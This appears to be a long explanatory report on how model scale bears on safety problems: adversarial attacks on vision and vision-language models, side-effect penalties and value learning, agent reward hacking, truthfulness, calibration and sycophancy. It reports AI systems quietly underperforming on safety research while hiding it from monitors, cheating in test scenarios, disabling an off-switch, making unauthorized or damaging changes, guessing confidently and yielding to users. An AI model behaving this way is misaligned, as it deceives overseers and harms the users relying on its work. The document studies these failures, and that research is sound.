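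A set with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every picture of a dog is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat. In a simplified mathematical model, the average squared distance from a random image to such a set was about 50, compared with 500 for a set with few dimensions.

CLIP has the same weakness despite its broad training. Its sets extended in more than 135,000 of about 150,000 dimensions, and the set for a string of random letters was as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were harder to attack, although even the most robust had sets far larger than the sets of real photographs. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove that shrinking the sets would make a network robust.

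Scale helps against image alterations that researchers choose in advance. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on images altered with patterned masks, blur, changes of style and other methods, without searching for each model's weakest point. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the share of images that fooled a model, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of 13.4 points. Larger models had usually trained on more data, so the two trends partly overlap. The most robust model, Meta's DINOv2, had trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of those used to train the next most robust models.

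In the same study, training on masked images helped a network handle new mask shapes but not new colors. Adversarial training has a similar limitation, because its designers must decide in advance which changes the attacker may make.

Broader training can even give attackers new options. CLIP learned to connect pictures with words, so writing on an object, such as an "iPod" note stuck to an apple, can mislead it. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on such images and others, and CLIP models lost significant accuracy on those designed to exploit the link between images and language.

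Adversarially trained networks also fail when the attacker is not limited to tiny changes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two such networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network labeled a picture a lion and the other labeled it a race car. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people about half the time, no better than chance, on the pictures made to set it against another network. A participant's choice matched the majority view of the other participants about 86% of the time.

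These pictures were designed to reveal the networks' weaknesses, so a fairer comparison uses 17 other adversarially trained models that were not used to make them. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants. Part of the original hope for robustness research was that networks would classify images as people do, but a higher score on the standard attack benchmark does not mean that a network does so.

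### More reasoning per image

There are still reasons to expect scale to solve the problem. AdvXL suggests that adversarial training keeps improving with size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that larger text classifiers need less defensive training relative to their pretraining. Reasoning models can also spend more computation on each input, which might let them detect that something is wrong with an image.

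Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this last idea at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They agreed that scaling pretraining alone had brought "limited (if any)" improvement, and quoted the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said of his field, "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". They then let a version of o1 that accepts images reason for longer, without any adversarial training. One test used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images that earlier researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning shown.

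McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't help much if the attack has already corrupted what the model perceives. They compared three related models on Attack-Bard, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered, direct answer | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
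|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | light | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | extensive | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

On attacked images, reasoning added 6.5 points for the model without adversarial training and 11 for the model with the most adversarial training. With only 200 images, the difference is nine images, which is weak evidence by itself. A stronger attack, with full access to each model, gave a clearer result. The researchers added to the prompt a sentence that correctly described the image, told the model to trust the sentence over the image, and repeated it up to five times. On average, the attacker then needed 63 steps instead of 25 to fool Delta2, but only about 7 instead of 6 to fool LLaVA.

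Size alone gave little protection against attack. Qwen-2.5-VL, a general model with 72 billion parameters, classified 57% of the unaltered images correctly and 13% of the attacked ones. Reasoning raised these figures to 67.5% and 18%. McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model, with thousands of tokens of reasoning per image, but this made it significantly more robust only after they had adversarially trained the part that processes images.

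One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The original model's reasoning mentioned the snout four times but concluded that it was absent, and the model gave the wrong answer. The adversarially trained version's reasoning noted the snout 28 times. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small, so newer ones may perceive attacked images better. For the models tested, though, longer reasoning worked best when added to the specialized defense. Both adversarially trained versions of LLaVA were still about 10 points less accurate than the original on unaltered images when all three used reasoning.

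## Teaching machines human values

In the 2010s, most AI safety researchers pictured an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a reward function, a formula that a programmer writes to score outcomes. Any such formula leaves out most of what people care about. Researchers spent years trying to fix this by inferring the missing values from human behavior or penalizing agents for disturbing their surroundings. Language models then learned much of what people care about by training on text, but they often don't act on it.

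### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five practical problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** rewarded for an office free of messes, it disables its own vision so that it won't find any.
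- **Scalable oversight:** nobody has time to check every decision, such as whether a stray object is trash or somebody's phone.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

A programmer who anticipates that a robot might break a vase can subtract points for it, but there are too many such accidents to list. Amodei and colleagues wrote that designers really want a robot to do its task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". In 2016, nobody knew how to give a machine that much common sense.

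### Inferring rewards from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, infers the rewards people seem to be pursuing from what they do. Suppose a woman always takes four steps around a vase when she could take two steps through it, and each step requires one point of effort. If she does this to keep the vase intact, then an intact vase is worth at least two points to her. But she might walk that way to look out of the window. Many reward functions fit the same behavior, so the method needs a lot of data or strong assumptions.

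*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, turned this into a game for two players, a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward function, but both receive the human's reward. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from teaching it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, notes that, as a result, performing the task as well as possible is not the best way for the human to teach the robot.

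The game was hard to solve even for small problems, because in the standard approach the number of actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible reward functions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor, which made larger versions solvable. In these, the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching. Amodei and colleagues had liked the idea but thought the field was far from a practical system with a rich enough model of people.

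### The price of a broken vase

The other remedy is to penalize the agent for changing the world more than its task needs, which doesn't require a model of people. The simplest version penalizes any difference from the starting state, but the agent would then also try to stop everyone else from changing anything.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed to penalize lost options instead. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus $\beta\, d(s; s')$, where

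$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\bigl(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the state after the agent's action, and $s'$ is the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing on that step. $S$ is the set of all possible states. In the simplest version, $R(s; x)$ is 1 if the agent can still get from $s$ to $x$, and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the share of all states that the action has made unreachable, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

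In a room of three by three squares, the agent starts in the middle of the left side, the goal is in the middle of the right side, and a vase is on the center square. Stepping onto the center breaks the vase. The agent can be on any of the eight other squares while the vase is intact and on any of the nine once it is broken, which makes 17 states.

Reaching the goal earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route breaks the vase but takes only two steps and earns 8 points, while the detour takes four and earns 6, so an agent without a penalty takes the direct route. With the penalty, the detour still earns 6, because all 17 states stay reachable. Breaking the vase makes the eight states with an intact vase permanently unreachable, so $d = 8/17$, or about 0.47. The agent takes the detour only if $\beta$ is above 4.25. If $\beta$ is 10, for example, the direct route earns only $8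 - 4.7 = 3.3$ points and the agent avoids the vase, but if $\beta$ is 2, the direct route earns about 7.1 and the agent still breaks it.

A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, which is intentional. An agent asked for an omelette has to break eggs.

Much of the difficulty is in choosing $s'$. Krakovna and colleagues imagined an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted and the vase broke, the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. Comparing with inaction on the last step only, as in the formula above, removes this incentive.

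Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli generalized the penalty in *Conservative Agency* (2019). Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to earn a set of other rewards. These rewards can be random, and as few as five were enough to make the agent behave carefully. The method penalizes gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being shut down has gained ability. Even so, the version that learned by trial and error disabled its off-switch in one test, because the effect came too late for the penalty to cover.

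These penalties were meant for agents that had no information about human preferences. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017), two leading reinforcement learning agents had to move a box that blocked their way, and both took irreversible actions that a slightly longer route would have avoided. More training did not reliably prevent side effects. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, trained agents for 5, 10 and 30 million steps in a more complex grid full of patterns they were supposed to leave alone. Side effects depended on the agent's capability relative to the size and complexity of the grid, sometimes in intricate ways.

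A real office has far too many states to count, and the formula treats them all alike. Using up a sheet of paper is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but telling which one matters requires knowing what people care about.

### Judgments learned from text

Language models acquired this kind of knowledge without either remedy. They were pretrained only to predict text, but predicting human writing requires learning what people complain about, apologize for and forbid, so they picked up the basic knowledge incidentally. When a user describes a plan to a modern chatbot and asks whether anyone would object, the answer usually covers the vase, the paper and the eggs.

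Reward inference also survived in a different form, as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method still infers what people want from what they choose. It became practical for open-ended requests partly because the reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which can already interpret the outputs.

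### The dispute over what MIRI predicted

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. MIRI, a nonprofit, had warned for many years about the difficulty of alignment, which means getting advanced AI to pursue what its makers intend. Barnett's claim was about specifying values, by which he meant obtaining a function that people can consult to learn how good an outcome is. He thought GPT-4 came close to being such a function, with judgment approaching an ordinary person's. An AI that only understood values internally would be less useful, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett did not say that alignment had become easy, or that MIRI had expected advanced AIs to misunderstand people.

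He relied on older MIRI texts. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined asking a genie to get your mother out of a building. The genie moves her away from the building's center without regard for whether she survives. Yudkowsky explained that "we value many things", so a safe wish would have to contain all the judgments you would make. MIRI's Nate Soares wrote in a 2016 paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he called the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because it was told to fill a cauldron, a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI.

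Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that understanding was never the hard part. Yudkowsky said he had always distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and expected a superintelligence to predict people well. Soares pointed to the abstract of the same 2016 paper, which warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". MIRI's technical agenda likewise said it was not enough to build systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals".

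Bensinger explained why goals should be harder to instill than knowledge. Training will correct an AI's false beliefs about chemistry because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI with the wrong goals can do chemistry just as well as one with the right goals. One commenter objected that developers can also correct wrong goals by penalizing bad conduct in training. The reply was that an AI with some unrelated goal might behave well in training because it had worked out that this served its goal, leaving no bad conduct to penalize.

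Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "human values". Barnett meant the judgments that ordinary people give when asked. Yudkowsky often meant what he called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. He had written in 2008 that the boundaries of a concept like "good" "can't be fully delineated in any training data". Soares accordingly thought that a machine's ability to answer moral dilemmas as well as a person was beside the point. He thought the hard part of specifying values was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and he put even this at less than a fifth of the whole problem.

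Barnett replied that Yudkowsky himself had advised developers to start with a limited AI that carries out specific tasks. Such an AI needs to know that curing cancer should not involve killing the patients, which does not require a complete theory of the good. MIRI's own reference pages had said that describing such a task safely was easier than describing all of human values, but "still difficult".

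The old texts support both sides. They repeatedly warn that an AI might understand people and not care, so it's wrong to say that MIRI changed its story after GPT-4. But they also present specifying ordinary wishes as a serious obstacle, and Barnett seems right that this proved easier than they suggested. MIRI's people conceded that they had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. Barnett's evidence is weaker where the texts only say that nobody could write out human intentions by hand, because GPT-4 did not need anyone to do so.

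It is less clear how reliable a language model's judgment would be if a powerful optimizer were using it as a target. Image classifiers that label ordinary photographs correctly still fail on images that an attacker has found by searching for errors. An agent that searches for plans its reward model rates highly is doing something similar, and some of the plans it finds may be terrible. Barnett acknowledged this risk and considered it a separate, unsolved problem.

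### Side effects in 2026

The box is still a problem for some language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models from 2025 text versions of the old gridworlds. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), pushing the box into the corner earns a visible score of 45 but a hidden safety score of 35, while the careful route earns 43 on both. The four models' visible scores averaged 6.4 to 9.5 points above their hidden ones, so the box probably got stuck in most runs.

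This is weak evidence about values, because the researchers deliberately withheld the goal and the rules. A grid of symbols alone doesn't show that anyone minds where the box ends up. Good scores could be just as misleading. In a test of whether agents accept being switched off, one model did very well because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect.

Office work is a fairer test, because training text covers both the tasks and the possible objections. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change they made against a list of what the user had authorized. In 15.2% of runs, the model made an unauthorized change. The table gives results for five of the models, in percent.

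| Model | Reached the goal | Made an unauthorized change | Acted on an ambiguous request without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 5.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 13.4 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5 | 25.9 | 60.0 |

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 were about equally good at the work, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes three times as often. Ambiguous requests led to the most unauthorized changes. When a user asked for "Alice's Q3 Plan email" to be forwarded and there were two, many models sent one, although they had been instructed to ask. When the request was clear, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The test counts any step the user hadn't permitted, even if it was harmless.

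Newer coding agents did much worse on tasks designed to trip them up. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make small changes to ordinary programming tasks until an agent completed the task but also did some specific damage. In one example, the user wants to append one file to another with a script that can safely run more than once. The agent prevents repeated copying by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to touch. Leading agents that had played no part in building the test, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the 150 tasks, but only 37% without the damage. The results show that stronger agents still fall into traps found with weaker ones, but not how often such damage happens in normal use, because Chen and colleagues chose tasks that weaker agents had failed.

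None of these tests asked the models beforehand whether the side effect would be objectionable, so some failures may be lapses of attention. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) comes closer to separating what models know from what they do. Its agents had either done a task correctly or found the work already correct, and were then falsely told it was wrong. They damaged the work in up to 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to confess and then make the harmful change, while stronger ones often did so after finding evidence that the work was right.

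The penalties of the 2010s now influence research mainly as ideas. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models by replacing its random rewards with scores from overseers, such as smaller models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions relative reachability as a forerunner but trains its agents on examples of forbidden actions. Researchers still have to define harm by hand when they test for it, using a list of authorized changes or a separate check for each task.

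### Reward hacking and propensity

Cheating on a task is harder to excuse as carelessness than side effects are. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios that gave AI agents a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

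All of these models can presumably explain why cheating is wrong, so the differences are more likely to reflect propensity (what a model tends to do) than knowledge or ability. The strongest models' low rates may be due to scale, but developers also train their models specifically not to cheat, and Gray Swan's comparison can't separate the two effects.

OpenAI staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with safety research. In a November 2026 study, the company held the model's ability roughly constant by giving it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capability description, without saying that it was holding back. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. An earlier model, GPT-5.6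 Sol, had shown essentially no gap between the two.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring, so ignorance of human values does not explain it. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The model may well have recognized a real moral problem, but it responded by quietly doing worse work, which left its users unable to correct it or even notice.

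The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. In a much simpler setting, Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) directly on the visible rewards of the gridworlds. The visible scores rose, but the hidden safety scores did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

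Much of the work on reward inference aimed to give machines ordinary knowledge of what people want, and scale therefore overtook that effort. Models no longer needed hand-written penalties to gain this knowledge, but scale did not reliably produce agents that avoid side effects or refuse to cheat. Scaling now also includes more reinforcement learning, which can make agents behave worse when the reward poorly measures what the developers intended.

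## Truthfulness, overconfidence and sycophancy

Researchers often group several language model faults under "honesty". A model may repeat a popular myth, present a guess as fact, or drop a correct answer because the user disagrees. These faults changed in different ways as models grew, so progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the others.

### Popular myths in TruthfulQA

A model that learns to predict human writing also learns human mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures this with 817 questions that some people would get wrong, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized version of GPT-3 answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

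Larger models do better on most tests but generally did worse on this one, a pattern called inverse scaling. A later contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected other examples. Lin and colleagues had expected this result because a larger model reproduces its training text, including the myths, more faithfully. The table gives their results for GPT-3 and for one person with internet access. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, and as informative if it helps answer the question.

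| Model or person | True (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| Person | 94 | – | 87 |

The small models did well partly by saying less, since "No comment" counts as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose a little with size, from 14% to 18%. But the share that were informative and false, and so likely to mislead people, rose from about 59% to 79%.

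The test was also somewhat unfair to the largest GPT-3. While writing the first 437 questions, Lin and colleagues discarded any that this model consistently got right. But the filtering can't explain the whole trend, because GPT-Neo/J, a family of models not used in the filtering, fell from 43.6% true at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion. And when the researchers changed a few words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

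### Why later models did better

With a prompt encouraging truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 model's share of true answers rose from 20% to 58%. Much of this gain came from noncommittal answers, since the share that were both true and informative rose by only 3 points.

Anthropic then trained one of its models to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Among the largest versions of this model, truthfulness rose with size. Without the training, it fell with size, as before. Size therefore seems to have helped only after the developers had trained the model to be truthful.

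The choice of training text may also matter. DeepMind filtered Gopher's pretraining data more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources, and Gopher also improved at the largest sizes. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 post-trained on human preferences, improved too. But the gains from size were slow. A simple extrapolation suggested that an InstructGPT model with $10^{20}$ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version of the test, compared with 95% for people. The extrapolation used only three data points per model, and Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice.

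Post-training greatly improved GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA without changing the model's size. The base model had been only slightly better than the earlier GPT-3.5. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the same training hardly changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Post-training apparently changed the model's answers much more than its underlying knowledge.

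Post-training doesn't always make models more truthful. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after post-training, mostly during the stage in which models imitate example answers. The effect presumably depends on whether the examples and ratings favor true answers.

Scale alone made language models more likely to repeat popular misconceptions, but the problem shrank once scale was combined with fairly cheap targeted training. It is hard to say how much of the problem remains, because TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021 and a recent model may score well partly because it memorized them.

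### Calibration before and after post-training

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answer a 70% probability. An overconfident model is right less often than its probabilities imply.

Pretraining produces calibration without anyone aiming at it. The training penalty for each prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model meets many questions with two possible answers and favors the right one 70% of the time. If it always gives its favorite a probability of 90%, its average penalty is

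$$-(0.7 \ln 0.9 + 0.3 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.76$$

If it gives its favorite 70%, the average penalty falls to about 0.61. Training therefore pushes the model's confidence toward its real accuracy.

Post-training often undoes a model's calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in five families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After post-training, the models typically gave their preferred answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Larger base models, up to 72 billion parameters, were only a little more certain than small ones, while post-training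 made models much more certain at every size.

Even a calibrated model will state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is how often its probabilities would misclassify a statement drawn from an even mix of valid and false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is small after pretraining.

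Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone its training text never mentions. The model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is close to one half and nearly every date it writes will be wrong. The proof leads to a rule of thumb for facts with no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

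A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the text it was trained to predict. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations, or confident falsehoods, are inevitable. Base models can be expected to hallucinate, but post-training could remove many of these errors.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations largely on how developers test their models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points more on average than admitting uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to train models that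 always guess.

They propose to add a confidence target $t$ to the instructions of existing tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, and one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. They want this rule in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while every other test still rewarded guessing.

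The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under the usual grading, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from that grading. *TruthRL* (2025) offers some experimental support. Its method uses reinforcement learning with a reward that distinguishes correct answers, hallucinations and admissions of uncertainty. It produced fewer hallucinations than the methods it was compared with, and it rarely hallucinated on questions that almost no method could answer, where the others hallucinated heavily.

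Users can't easily detect guesses from the wording. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time and answers without one 40% of the time, so hedging signals a higher risk of error, but unhedged answers are also often wrong. Some questions left out necessary context, such as whom or what they were about. When models answered these anyway, they mentioned the gap or stated their assumptions in only 5.7% of cases.

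### Guessing rates in 2026

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}$$

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 25%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

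In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 50% in late October. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All four are leading models, so models of similar general strength can differ widely in how often they guess.

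A model that answers fewer questions correctly can still score higher on the test if it guesses less, because the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. Based on the published figures, Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, while Opus 5.5 answered about 65% correctly and about 17% wrongly.

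A low hallucination rate doesn't require a large model. In an earlier version of its rankings, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get such a rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. Developers' own figures may use other definitions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours, but neither number is comparable with Artificial Analysis's rates.

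Gemini 3 Flash, one generation before Gemini 4, had a rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. The test has changed since then, and the models differ in more than age, but such a large drop looks more like a change in training than a by-product of size. Scale alone has not removed overconfidence. Targeted training can probably reduce guessing a lot, but the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that some developers have not prioritized it or have not found a way to do it without giving up something else.

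### Larger models agreed more

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, even when it is wrong. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones repeated a user's stated opinions more often. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the test, which asks for views on politics, philosophy and language research after the user has stated an opinion, to Google's PaLM. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased agreement with the user by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion added another 10.0%. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, increased agreement by 26.0% in the smallest model.

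Wei and colleagues also tested the models on arithmetic, because agreeing with a user about politics might just be politeness. All the instruction-tuned models except the smallest nearly always rejected claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed the sum, the models tended to agree.

Human feedback was the next suspected cause of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. When users responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. They then analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, although people also favored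 truthful responses.

Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters were also less reliable on harder misconceptions, so collecting more ratings from non-experts would not fully solve the problem.

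Human feedback is only part of the cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and that only some forms increased during it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that people in three preference datasets preferred the more validating response only slightly on average, and often when agreement was appropriate.

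User feedback can still do obvious damage. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had relied too much on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Some testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because users in trials liked it.

### Two kinds of giving in

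The early studies disagreed about base models. For example, nostalgebraist reran one of Anthropic's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Yao and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by separating how firmly a model holds an answer from how hard the user pushes. They measure firmness as a gap between log-probabilities:

$$\text{gap} = \ln p(\text{model's answer}) - \ln p(\text{user's suggestion})$$

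A user's suggestion shrinks the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's own answer and the user's, and the model switches only if the gap falls below zero. If the model gives its own answer 80% and the user's 10%, the gap is about 2.1. If it gives them 45% and 30%, the gap is only about 0.4. A suggestion that shrinks either gap by 1 changes the model's answer only in the second case.

Base models already gave some weight to the user's claim when it came before the question, and they gave it more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Much of the effect didn't require deference, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

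Models' tendency to give in when a user disagreed came mostly from post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models largely kept their correct answers, but every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base model did. If the user also named a wrong answer, post-trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases, and most gave up high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones. These models are small and answered without reasoning first, so leading models may behave differently.

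De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters gave in to pressure placed in the same message as the question. Larger instruction-tuned models gave in less often. Larger base models knew the right answers more firmly but were also slightly easier to push, and how often they gave in showed no clear trend with size. Instruction tuning usually made models above 7 billion parameters more resistant, but it sometimes made smaller ones much less resistant.

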